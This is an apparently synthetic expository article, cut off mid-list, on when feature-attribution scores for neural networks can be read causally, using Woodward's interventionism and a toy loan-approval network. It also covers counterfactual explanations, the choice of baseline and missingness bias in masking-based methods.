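# Causal interpretation of interventional attribution methods for neural networks

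## Attribution scores and the interventionist account of causation

An attribution method gives each input feature of a neural network an attribution score for its contribution to the network's output. People usually want these scores to answer causal questions. An applicant rejected by a bank's model wants to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision, and an auditor may want to know whether the applicant's postcode made the difference. Both are asking what the output would have been if a feature had taken another value. An attribution score can answer this question only for some methods, some ways of changing the feature, and some meanings of "cause".

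### What a network computes

A neural network is a function built out of simple arithmetic. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. It repeats this over several layers, and the last layer gives the output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a body of examples. After that the weights stay as they are, and the same input always gives the same output. (A chatbot's replies vary because a random draw follows the network's computation.)

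The input features are the numbers that go into the network. A feature may be the brightness of one pixel in an image classifier, a word or piece of a word in a language model, or one entry on the application form in a credit model. A configuration assigns a value to every feature. A run is one pass of the network on one input.

A very small network will serve as the example throughout. It approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor, or has both a high income and a clean credit record. Let x1 be 1 if there is a guarantor and 0 if not, and let x2 and x3 record high income and clean record in the same way. The network computes

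s = x1 + ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1)

f = s − ReLU(s − 1)

where ReLU, the most familiar of the nonlinear functions, leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. An output f = 1 means approval and f = 0 refusal. The term ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1), or h for short, equals 1 only when income and record are both good. So s counts the routes to approval that are open to the applicant, and the second line caps that count at 1. Three yes-or-no features allow eight configurations:

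| Guarantor x1 | High income x2 | Clean record x3 | h | s | Output f | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | C |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | A |

Three of the approved applicants recur as examples. Applicant A = (1,1,1) has a guarantor, the income and the record. Applicant B = (1,0,0) has only a guarantor, and applicant C = (0,1,1) has the income and the record but no guarantor.

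### What an attribution looks like

An attribution for one run is a list of numbers, one per feature. For applicant A, the numbers might be 0.7 for the guarantor, 0.2 for income and 0.1 for the record. For an image, the list has one number per pixel, and software usually displays it as a heat map, or saliency map, laid over the picture.

Four kinds of method account for most of what follows:

- Occlusion covers or replaces part of the input and records how far the output moves.
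- Gradient methods, which *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) traces to work of 2010 and 2014, take the slope of the output with respect to a feature, that is, how fast the output changes when the feature changes by a tiny amount.
- Integrated gradients, a method of 2017, averages such slopes along a path from a fixed reference input, the baseline, to the actual input.
- A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to the output over all orders in which features can be added, often measured, as in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), from the model's average prediction.

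These methods give different numbers for the same run, and the numbers alone don't show which of them, if any, describes a cause. Yet the field's standard definition of an attribution, the effect of an input feature on the output, suggests a causal reading. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) adopt this definition and call this "an inherently causal question", but add that the usual methods do not properly answer it. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner raise a related doubt about whether attributions are strong enough evidence to rule out a false hypothesis about how a network works.

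*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects several experimental results that support this doubt. Saliency maps can still look plausible after researchers replace the trained weights with random ones. An adversary can also construct inputs that change the map at will without changing the prediction. A plausible-looking map is therefore poor evidence that the highlighted features caused the prediction. Checking whether they did requires an account of causation that is independent of the attribution method.

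### Causes as handles

On the interventionist account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The philosopher James Woodward worked out this account at length in *Making Things Happen* (2003), and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of its mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, earlier philosophers had the same underlying idea but explained causes as means that a free agent could use to bring something about. This explanation had trouble with causes that no agent can manipulate, such as the moon's pull on the tides. Woodward and Pearl instead count any process with the right causal structure as an intervention, whether or not a person carries it out.

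Baumgartner's *The Logical Form of Interventionism* analyses the definition of a direct cause in Woodward's book. Under this definition, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, when a possible intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all the other variables in the set stay fixed at some value. The other variables need not be fixed at their actual values, and one suitable setting is enough.

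An intervention, roughly, sets a variable to a chosen value from outside without changing anything else except through that variable. The encyclopedia gives Woodward's requirements as four conditions on an intervention I that is to test whether X causes Y:

- I alone determines X, so that X's usual causes lose their hold on it.
- I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
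- I leaves Y's other causes at the values they had, except those that lie on the path from X to Y.

*Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) describes a drug trial that shows why these conditions matter. The experimenter assigns patients to treatment or control and compares recoveries. If the patients who get the drug were healthier to begin with, the comparison fails because the assignment is correlated with another cause of recovery. If patients learn that they are in the treatment group and are encouraged by it, the assignment affects recovery through a placebo effect as well as through the drug. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, the bacterium's death also causes recovery, but this does not undermine the experiment because it is part of the causal path being tested.

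Critics have long objected that this account is circular because it defines an intervention in causal terms. Woodward concedes that it does not reduce causation to something non-causal, but he replies that the conditions on an intervention I concern only how I relates to X and to Y's other causes. They do not include whether X causes Y, which is the question at issue. This reply seems sufficient here, because someone evaluating an attribution wants to know which features a given network's output depends on and does not need a theory of what causation ultimately is.

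### Setting a value and observing it

A correlation between two variables can disappear when an intervention sets one of them. A barometer reading and a storm both depend on atmospheric pressure, so a low reading is a good sign of a storm. Woodward imagines an experimenter who sets the dial to a high or low reading chosen by a random number generator and nails it in place. The readings then no longer predict the weather. In Pearl's notation, P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases in which X was observed to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y after an intervention has set X to x. If X is the barometer reading and Y is the storm, only the first probability varies with x.

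The same gap opens in the loan network as soon as the features go together among the applicants. Suppose that everyone with a high income also has a guarantor and nobody else does, perhaps because both come from having rich parents, and that clean records are spread evenly. The bank then sees four kinds of applicant in equal numbers: (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). The network refuses the first two and approves the last two. Among these people high income predicts approval perfectly:

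P(f = 1 | x2 = 1) = 1 and P(f = 1 | x2 = 0) = 0.

Now set income by intervention and leave guarantor and record alone. With x2 set to 1 for everybody, the network approves three of the four kinds, all except the applicant with neither guarantor nor clean record. With x2 set to 0 for everybody it still approves the two kinds who have guarantors:

P(f = 1 | do(x2 = 1)) = 3/4 and P(f = 1 | do(x2 = 0)) = 1/2.

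The difference is 1 in the records but only 1/4 under intervention. The rest came from the guarantors. A score that measured the correlation would give income most of the credit for approvals it could not have affected.

### A trained network as a structural causal model

Pearl's tool for such calculations is the structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, while each endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) calls a full assignment of values to the exogenous variables a "context". Given a context, working through the equations in order gives the value of every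 endogenous variable.

Writing a network in this form takes no discovery, because the network already is a list of equations. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, does it for a small network with two hidden layers: the input is exogenous, the hidden activations and the output are endogenous, and the layer functions are the structural equations. No randomness enters inside the network, so a given input under a given intervention has exactly one result. For the loan network the model reads

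h := ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1)

s := x1 + h

f := s − ReLU(s − 1)

with x1, x2 and x3 as variables that nothing else in the model determines. The sign ":=" marks a direction. The value of s follows from x1 and h, and forcing s to some value would leave x1 and h as they were. Take applicant B and set x1 to 0. Then h is still 0, s drops from 1 to 0, and the output goes from approval to refusal. The presence of the guarantor made the difference to that decision.

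Chattopadhyay and colleagues state that every layered feedforward network, one in which values pass only from each layer to the next, has a corresponding structural causal model. Substituting the hidden equations into one another reduces this model to one that contains only inputs and outputs. Input attribution requires only the reduced model, which for the loan network is the table above.

Their construction assumes that the inputs do not cause one another. The inputs may still have a common cause outside the model, as income and guarantor did in the imagined pool of applicants. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the example of neighbouring pixels, which usually vary together because one scene produced them all, though someone could recolour one patch without changing its neighbours. The assumption fails for a network that takes its own output as its next input, as in sequence prediction.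 It can also mislead if the question is about the applicant's life rather than the application form. In life, a higher income may help an applicant keep a clean credit record, but in the network x2 has no influence on x3.

### Every intervention is available

Anyone with access to the loan network can run applicant B with a guarantor, run the identical applicant without one, and subtract one output from the other. Most sciences do not allow this comparison. A medical researcher, for example, cannot both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from the same patient under the same circumstances, so trials compare groups. Overwriting x1 with a chosen number meets Woodward's conditions almost by construction, because the overwriting alone fixes x1, the number affects the output only through the equation for s, and the other features do not change. The test is hard to spoil, but a careless experimenter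 could do so, for instance by altering only applicants with bad records and then comparing them, as a group, with everyone else.

Hidden variables are just as open to manipulation. Millière and Buckner compare the study of networks to neuroscience, where researchers act on particular receptors with drugs, knock out genes or switch on modified neurons with light. In an artificial network, an engineer can silence a unit by setting its value to zero. They also point out that full access to the architecture and weights does not make a large network intelligible. With that access, however, the question "what would the output be if this value were different?" has a definite answer, which can be found by running the network once more.

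Woodward defines causation in terms of possible interventions. On Baumgartner's reading, the 2003 theory makes a causal claim false when no intervention on the supposed cause is possible, whereas a 2008 paper by Woodward treats such a claim as ill-defined. The two versions disagree only when it is impossible to intervene or to hold other variables fixed. This disagreement doesn't arise for neural networks, because any input or hidden value can be set and held fixed.

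*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that an intervention in the world tests a causal model that nobody knows yet, while interventions on a network's neurons reproduce an architecture that its builders already know. But in a typical network, a chain of connections leads from every input to the output, so the architecture alone would make every feature a candidate cause. Researchers still have to find out which changes to which features, in which configurations, affect the output and by how much.

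Each such question takes little compute to answer, but there may be far too many of them. *Matryoshka attribution* notes that a complete causal account of n components requires interventions on every subset of them, because the components may not combine additively. This takes 2^n runs, which is 8 for three components and more than a billion for thirty.

### What the interventions leave open

Even the complete table does not determine what to call a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the effect of changing X from one value to another as the difference between the two resulting values of Y, in stated background circumstances. The definition has to include the circumstances because the difference depends on them in nonlinear systems. Changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 for applicant B, who has neither the income nor the clean record, but does not change it for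 applicant A, who has both.

Applicant A is a difficult case because no single change to the application alters the network's decision. If the guarantor is removed, the high income and clean record are still enough for approval. If either of those is removed, the guarantor is enough. Yet it would be odd to conclude that nothing about the application caused the approval. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that two or more causes are each enough for the outcome, so removing one changes nothing. (Here one of the two causes is a pair, income together with record.) Woodward's 2000 paper explicitly sets such cases aside, which would be hard to justify for neural networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that large networks are full of redundant pathways, so disabling one part may leave the behaviour intact while another compensates, and that several incompatible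 causal explanations can then fit the same behaviour.

Two people can therefore agree on every row of the table and still disagree about income. One points out that income is a cause of approval in this network, since it decides the outcome when there is no guarantor and the record is clean. The other replies that A would have got the loan on a low income too. The first person means a cause in the general sense defined in Woodward's book, where some intervention on the feature changes the output in some configuration of the other features. We will call such a feature a "total cause", although Woodward reserves that term for a cause that has a net effect when all its routes to the outcome are combined. The second person means an actual cause, one that brought about the output in a particular run. An attribution score of 0.2 for income might be accurate for one kind of cause but not the other.

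## Deciding which causal question an attribution should answer

Woodward's book distinguishes total, actual, direct and contributing causes. Van der Galiën (2018) sets out the four definitions in *Making Things Happen*, a critical study that shares the book's title.

### Woodward's four kinds of cause

X is a total cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of Y's values. The experimenter sets only X, and everything X influences changes with it. This can hide a causal connection, as in the following example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with numbers added. Suppose each extra unit of X directly adds 2 to Y but also adds 1 to a third variable Z, and each unit of Z subtracts 2 from Y. The two effects cancel, so no intervention on X alone changes Y, and X is not a total cause of Y.

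X is still a direct cause of Y, because Y does change if the experimenter holds Z fixed while changing X.

X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and some intervention on X changes Y while the variables off that chain stay fixed at some value. The chain alone is not enough. In a well-known example that Van der Galiën repeats, a dog bites off a terrorist's right forefinger, so the terrorist presses a bomb's button with the left one. The bite caused the use of the left hand, which caused the explosion, but the bomb would have gone off without the bite.

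These three definitions concern variables in general, as in "aspirin relieves headaches". An actual cause belongs to one occasion, such as the aspirin that relieved John's headache on Tuesday. In Woodward's initial definition, X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if both values occurred and an intervention on X would change Y along some route from X to Y while Y's direct causes off that route keep their actual values. Suppose one person poisons a desert traveller's water and another punctures the canteen, so the traveller dies of thirst without drinking any poison. If the traveller's poison intake is held at its actual value of zero, undoing the puncture would save the traveller, so the puncture was an actual cause. Undoing the poisoning would not save the traveller, so the poisoning was not an actual cause, even though poisoned water kills people in general.

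This definition fails when two marksmen shoot a prisoner at the same moment, because either shot alone would have killed him. To handle such overdetermined cases, Woodward's 2003 book uses a solution from Christopher Hitchcock and from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Variables off the route may take values other than their actual ones, provided that this change alone would leave the outcome as it was. The permitted values form a "redundancy range". Since the prisoner dies even if the second marksman holds fire, the test of the first shot may assume that he did. Whether the prisoner dies then depends on the first shot, so that shot is an actual cause. The same reasoning makes the second shot an actual cause too. Woodward concedes that some people's intuitions differ here and recommends trusting the pattern of dependence over intuition.

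### The four kinds applied to input features

If the only variables are the loan network's inputs and output, no feature influences another, so each has only one route to the output, a direct one. The direct causes and the contributing causes are therefore the same features, those for which some change alters the output in some configuration of the others. The same condition identifies the total causes as long as the applicant may vary, because no route through another feature can cancel the effect. Income would not be a total cause if the other features had to keep their values from run B, so the definition used here mentions configurations explicitly.

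The distinctions between direct, contributing and total causes return once the set of variables includes the hidden ones. The output f depends directly on s alone, so with s in the set, income is a contributing cause of approval but no longer a direct one. In another network, two hidden units might carry a feature's influence to the output with opposite weights, so that their contributions cancel exactly on every input. The feature would then be a contributing cause relative to the larger set, but not a cause relative to the inputs and output alone. Van der Galiën quotes Woodward as saying that patterns of counterfactual dependence are in a sense "more basic" than facts about total or direct causes. For input attribution, the total cause is the useful general notion, because an applicant who wants to know what the decision depended on has no use for a contributing cause that never changes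 the decision.

High income is a total cause of approval, but B's low income was not an actual cause of its approval. Raising income changes (0,0,1), which the network refuses, to (0,1,1), which it approves. Raising B's income changes (1,0,0) to (1,1,0), and the network approves both. Considering the redundancy range does not change this result, because the network approves low-income applicants only if they have a guarantor. Every permitted setting therefore keeps the guarantor in place, and income makes no difference when there is a guarantor. The guarantor, as already shown, was an actual cause of B's approval.

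When input features do not influence one another, a feature is a total cause exactly when it is an actual cause in at least one possible run. If a feature is an actual cause in some run, then some change to it alters the output in some configuration of the other features, so it is a total cause. Conversely, if changing a feature from v to v′ alters the output in some configuration of the others, then the feature is an actual cause in the run that combines v with that configuration.

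"Total cause" is easy to confuse with "total effect". A total effect is an amount, the sum of a variable's direct and indirect effects for a given change in given circumstances. In the example of the cancelling routes, the total effect is 2 − 2 = 0 for each unit of X. In run B, the total effect of raising income from 0 to 1 is also 0, although income is a total cause in the network. No feature here affects the output through other inputs, so each feature's total effect on the output equals its direct effect. A feature that raised the output in half of the configurations and lowered it equally in the other half would be a total cause with an average effect of zero.

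### Two standards for a correct attribution

Let x be the input of the run, x_i the value of feature i in x, and z a setting of all the other features. Let f(v, z) be the output when feature i has value v and the others are set to z.

The single-run standard counts an attribution as correct if it picks out the actual causes of f(x). In the simplest case these are but-for causes. Writing z(x) for the values that the other features have in x, feature i is a but-for cause if

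f(v, z(x)) ≠ f(x) for some value v.

*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) calls a cause a "counterfactual cause" if changing it alone changes the outcome, and treats an actual cause that needs additional changes elsewhere as weaker. Definitions of actual cause differ in which contingencies they allow. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* adopts the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, which allows variables to be held fixed only at their actual values.

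The all-configuration standard compares an attribution with the set

D_i = {z : f(v, z) ≠ f(v′, z) for some values v and v′}.

This set contains every setting of the other features in which a change to feature i matters. Feature i is a total cause exactly when D_i is not empty. For the loan network, the two standards give these answers:

| Feature | Settings of the others in which it matters (D_i) | But-for cause in run A? | In run B? | In run C? |
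|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | All except high income with clean record | No | Yes | No |
| High income | No guarantor, clean record | No | No | Yes |
| Clean record | No guarantor, high income | No | No | Yes |

An attribution method does not have to aim for either standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as splitting a single prediction into contributions from the features, and distinguishes this from asking how the prediction would change under an intervention. For run B, the scores 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 add up to the output of 1, but they assign positive contributions to B's low income and poor record, even though neither contributed to the approval. The paper calls confusing attribution with causal analysis a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

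The all-configuration standard also requires a decision about which configurations to include. Woodward discusses a similar problem, in which a fielder catches a cricket ball in front of a brick wall with a window behind it. Without the wall, the catch would have saved the window. Woodward denies that the catch prevented the window from breaking, because the wall's absence is not a possibility we should take seriously. Deciding which possibilities are serious is partly a matter of judgement, but determining what would happen in each is not. An auditor of a lending model likewise has to decide whether a dependence that appears only for a ten-year-old applicant with a mortgage counts against the model.

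### Matching the standard to the purpose

*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) argues that people ask for many types of explanation, which suit different methods and applications. It arranges these types partly along an axis from particular to general. Four common purposes fall at different points on that axis.

Someone who has to explain one refusal needs the single-run standard. Applicant D = (0,0,1) has a clean record but neither a guarantor nor a high income. Either a guarantor or a high income would have secured the loan, so the absence of each is a but-for cause of the refusal. D's clean record is not a but-for cause, because D would also have been refused with a bad one. The all-configuration standard counts the record as a cause anyway, since it decides the outcome for other applicants. A refusal letter based on that standard would therefore give D's clean record as a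 reason for the refusal.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a similar error. In its example, a lender denies a loan to Alice, a woman with bad credit, because of her gender. According to the paper, SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, tends to split responsibility for the denial about evenly between gender and credit, while an analysis of actual causes attributes the denial to gender alone. The even split would encourage Alice to repair her credit and weaken her case for discrimination.

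Advice on what an applicant could change also starts from that applicant's input, but a list of but-for causes can omit options that would work. For an applicant with none of the three items, finding a guarantor is the only single change that brings approval. Raising income and clearing the record together would work too, so the search has to cover combinations. It must also leave out causes the applicant cannot alter, such as age. If this applicant relied on the all-configuration standard, they would wrongly conclude that raising income alone is worthwhile, and they would be refused again.

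The single-run standard is dangerous for an audit of whether a model ever uses a protected feature. If x2 recorded the applicant's sex instead of income, it would be a but-for cause in only two of the eight possible runs, (0,0,1) and (0,1,1). An auditor who examined only some of the other six would find that sex made no difference to those decisions and might clear a model that discriminates. The all-configuration standard would reveal the dependence, but it does not establish that any particular applicant was harmed by it. For example, an applicant with inputs (0,0,0) would be refused whatever the value of x2.

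Predicting behaviour on new inputs also requires the full all-configuration standard. Someone who learned from run B that only the guarantor mattered would wrongly predict a refusal for applicant C, who has no guarantor. A list of total causes would not help much, because it includes all three features. The prediction requires the sets D_i and the direction in which each change moves the output, which for this network amounts to knowing the rule.

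### Single counterfactuals or general rules

Philosophers and researchers in explainable AI disagree about how much of such a rule an explanation has to contain. The dispute began in 2017, when Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed explaining a decision by naming some features and their values, and stating which other values would have produced a different decision with everything else unchanged. An algorithm usually searches for the smallest change that reverses the decision. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) gives the example of Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate with an income of $32,000, whose loan application a bank's model declined. He would have got the loan with an income of $35,000.

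Philosophers have tested this approach against the Pearl–Woodward account of causation, and it does better on truth than on completeness. If changing one feature reverses the decision, that feature is a cause. If several features have to change together, they can be grouped into a single variable, which then passes Woodward's test, and each feature is part of a cause. (The group must not contain an idle member. A change to both D's guarantor and D's record reverses the refusal, but the record does no work in it. A search for the smallest change would drop it.)

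Completeness fails because the algorithm searches for the smallest change. D would have got the loan with a guarantor or with a high income. If the bank's measure of distance makes finding a guarantor the smaller change, the algorithm may return only that one, and D never learns that income was also a cause. A dishonest bank could keep race off every list by choosing a measure that always counts a change of race as larger than a change of income. Even an honest bank will leave race out if it reports only changes an applicant can make. Applicants therefore need a list of all the causes to contest a decision, and a separate list of feasible changes to do better next time. Compiling the complete list may take a great deal of computation, because it requires testing groups of features as well as single ones.

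The complete list of causes depends on how the other features are held fixed. If D's other features are held at their actual values, the single causes are guarantor and income. Under the definition that Baumgartner analyses, the other features may be fixed at any values, so the list also includes the clean record. The first list answers D's question about the refusal. The second is a list of total causes and should not be the basis for D's refusal letter.

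White and d'Avila Garcez accept that a counterfactual instance identifies causes, but object that it is a shallow explanation because it omits the causes' relative importance, the shape of each one's influence and any interactions. For example, the instance doesn't show whether the model ignored Mr Jones's income until it reached exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. On Woodward's theory, an explanation needs a generalisation that relates changes in the cause to changes in the effect, and that correctly gives both the actual outcome and at least one different outcome under an intervention. White and d'Avila Garcez therefore want an equation alongside the instances. Their method, CLEAR, fits one to the model's behaviour near the input and checks it against real outputs. For one person, a network gave a 0.26 probability of earning more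 than $50,000. Changing marital status to "married" raised the output to 0.57, while the fitted equation gave 0.61.

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, also draws on Woodward's theory and argues that a counterfactual explains only when it suggests a rule. If a baseball breaks a window, "it would not have broken had the ball been slower" sounds like an explanation because everyone knows the rule that glass breaks when hit fast enough. "It would not have broken had the Earth been heavier" may also be true, since stronger gravity would have brought the ball down early, but it explains nothing to someone who cannot see why. Image classifiers produce many counterfactuals of this kind. One classifier labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labelled the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue.

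The rule has to cover both the actual case and the contrasting one. Buijsman finds that LORE, a method that returns rules, narrowly misses this requirement. One of its outputs gives a rule for refusing young clerks who have no car and an income of 800, and separately reports that an income above 900 would lead to approval, but it doesn't cover the incomes in between. A rule can also be too complete. A table of the model's output for every possible input would be perfectly general but would help nobody, so Buijsman prefers rules in more abstract terms, such as "the image is mostly yellow" instead of the values of a thousand pixels.

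Experiments with users partly support this position. In a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues, which Buijsman cites, participants who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision did no better than participants who saw no explanation, both at identifying the decisive factor and at predicting the system's behaviour. Participants who saw a rule identified the factor more often, but their predictions were no better, possibly because each rule applied to only one decision. But two earlier studies by Lim and colleagues found that rules led to the most accurate predictions.

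The case for single instances is stronger than these criticisms suggest. An instance is exactly true of the network, and anyone with access can confirm it with one more run, whereas CLEAR's equation was off by 0.04 in its own example. Buijsman grants that counterfactuals are easier to find than rules, and White and d'Avila Garcez grant that an accurate equation may be too complex for a bank customer, who may only want to know which features mattered most. Mr Jones can act on the $35,000 figure without knowing the shape of the curve, as long as a rise in his income would not change the other entries on his form. White and d'Avila Garcez cite work by Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues showing that this condition often fails, which makes the recommended change needlessly demanding or ineffective. But an equation for the network would not solve this problem, which arises from causal links in the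 applicant's life.

The objections also concern explanation, which on Woodward's theory requires more than causation does. One instance can be enough to support a causal claim. If two applications differ only in race and the model approves one and refuses the other, then race is a total cause of its decisions and an actual cause of that refusal, even if nobody can state the rule. But showing that race never matters requires either a rule that covers every configuration or a check of all of them.

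## Choosing the intervention on a feature

Each feature of the loan network has only two values, so there is only one way to change it. An income in dollars has thousands of other possible values, and an image patch has more than anyone could list. The question "Did income cause the refusal?" is incomplete when income is in dollars, because the answer may depend on which other income is used for comparison. Every causal claim about a feature is about the difference made by its having one value rather than another.

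*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on a review by Miller, who found that people explain events by answering questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?" Such questions contrast two outcomes, which Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues call the fact and the foil in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021). A job candidate's degree helps explain why a firm hired that candidate rather than nobody, but not why it preferred them to another candidate with the same degree. A claim about a feature needs a second contrast, between two values of the feature. A full claim might be that an income of $40,000 rather than $60,000 led to a refusal rather than an approval.

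### One income with two opposite scores

Suppose income enters the loan network as a continuous number in units of $100,000, and the bank approves any output of 0.5 or more. Applicant E has no guarantor, an income of $40,000 and a clean record, so the input is (0, 0.4, 1). The network computes h = ReLU(0.4 + 1 − 1) = 0.4 and s = 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. Since s is below the cap of 1, f = 0.4 and the bank refuses the loan. The bank's four applicants earn $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $120,000, an average of $60,000.

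Take income's score to be the output with E's actual income minus the output with a replacement value:

zero income: f(0, 0.4, 1) − f(0, 0, 1) = 0.4 − 0 = +0.4

mean income: f(0, 0.4, 1) − f(0, 0.6, 1) = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2

Both scores are correct. E's income added 0.4 compared with having no income and cost 0.2 compared with having an average one.

The negative score does not mean that a higher income would hurt E. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) argues that the sign should show which way a change in the feature moves the output. In its example, a classifier for Alzheimer's disease, the volume of the hippocampus (a brain region) should have a positive attribution if a larger volume points towards health. Dividing each of E's scores by the corresponding difference in income gives this direction. The results are 0.4/0.4 = 1 and −0.2/−0.2 = 1, so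 the output rises with income in both comparisons.

The replacement value also affects whether income counts as a cause of the refusal at all. E would still have been refused with zero income, but would have been approved with the mean income. Income is therefore a but-for cause, but a test that used only zero would have missed it. A replacement that does not change the output shows only that switching from the actual value to that one makes no difference.

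*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports the same conflict in real networks. For the same model and input, integrated gradients can give most features attributions of opposite sign when the baseline is changed from zero to the mean. The survey explains this by noting that the two baselines correspond to different questions, and does not consider it a defect of the method. It faults researchers who leave the baseline unstated or present one baseline's result as the only correct one.

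### The usual replacement values

A typical network takes a fixed number of inputs and cannot run with one of them missing, so attribution software has to replace a feature's value with another, although most of it labels this intervention as removing the feature. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the replacement is ambiguous because the value that stands for "missing" is also an ordinary value of the feature. For example, a black pixel may stand for no information or be part of a black cat.

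*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) and *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) list the common replacements for a feature's value, each of which measures a different effect of the feature on the model's output.

| Replacement value | What would the output be if … | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | the feature were 0? | It misses the influence of a feature that is already 0 |
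| Dataset mean | the feature had its average value? | No real case may have that value |
| Blur | the fine detail were lost? | It favours regions with fine detail |
| Random noise | the value were nearby, or anywhere in its range? | The result depends on the spread of the noise |
| Values from other inputs | the value came from another case, on average? | Opposite effects can cancel |
| Value from a chosen input | the feature were as it is in that case? | The answer holds for that contrast only |

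Replacing a feature with zero can't reveal its effect if the feature is already zero. Applicant D from the previous section has inputs (0,0,1), and the missing guarantor and the low income were both but-for causes of D's refusal. Both features are already 0, so replacing them with 0 changes nothing and gives each a score of 0. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the same effect in images, where a fixed baseline hides the importance of any region whose colour is close to it. The meaning of zero also depends on how the data is scaled. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, zero is mid-grey.

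A mean can be an impossible value, such as half a guarantor. Using values from other inputs avoids this but measures something slightly different. If E's income is replaced by each of the four incomes in turn, the outputs are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, where the network has capped the last output at 1. Their average is 0.55, so income's score is 0.4 − 0.55 = −0.15 rather than −0.2. The four separate scores are +0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.6, and the average hides that they differ in sign. *The Explanation Game* (2019) therefore argues that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference cases deliberately, to pose a specific question. E might want a comparison with applicants whom the bank only just approved, which an average over all applicants would not provide.

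### Inputs unlike the training data

Blanking out part of an image can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to what was covered. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of photographs and ran the masked images through ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. It labelled one masked picture of a flatworm "crossword puzzle" and another "jigsaw puzzle". Across many images, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as mazes and cartons. Predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first.

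The black squares did cause these outputs, so it is true that turning these pixels black changes the label. But this does not show that the covered part of the flatworm caused the original label, because training adjusts a network's behaviour only on inputs like the training examples, and pictures full of black squares are unlike those examples.

The effect is large enough to make explanations unreliable. LIME, a popular attribution method, masks regions of an image and scores each region by its effect on the output. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight masking colours and compared the regions it ranked highest. For ResNet-50, the rankings from different colours agreed hardly more than random rankings would.

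A dishonest developer can exploit the same weakness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack in which a model discriminates among real applicants but makes unbiased predictions on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations show no discrimination.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use a measure that can reveal the problem before anyone trusts the scores. Let p_c be the share of clean inputs that the network assigns to class c, and q_c the share of masked inputs. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions,

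bias = Σ q_c ln(q_c / p_c), summed over all classes c,

which is 0 when the shares match. Suppose a classifier labels half of its clean brain scans "tumour" but only a tenth of the masked ones. The bias is then 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.37. A high value can have an innocent explanation, since a mask that covers the tumour ought to change the label. A useful control is to mask only regions that should not matter. Sridhar and colleagues found that the drift towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided the central patches where tumours were most likely to be. A low value is not conclusive either, because errors in opposite directions can leave the shares unchanged.

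Several remedies exist, and each alters what the resulting claim is about:

- Engineers can train the network on masked inputs. Jain and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the false changes in ResNet-50, but the scores then describe the retrained network.
- A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches called tokens, can run without some of them. Jain and colleagues found that it usually kept its original label or chose a related one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also gives examples that ResNet-50 misclassified and vision transformers did not. Built-in support for missing values is no guarantee, however: Sridhar and colleagues found that it could increase the bias in XGBoost, a method based on decision trees.
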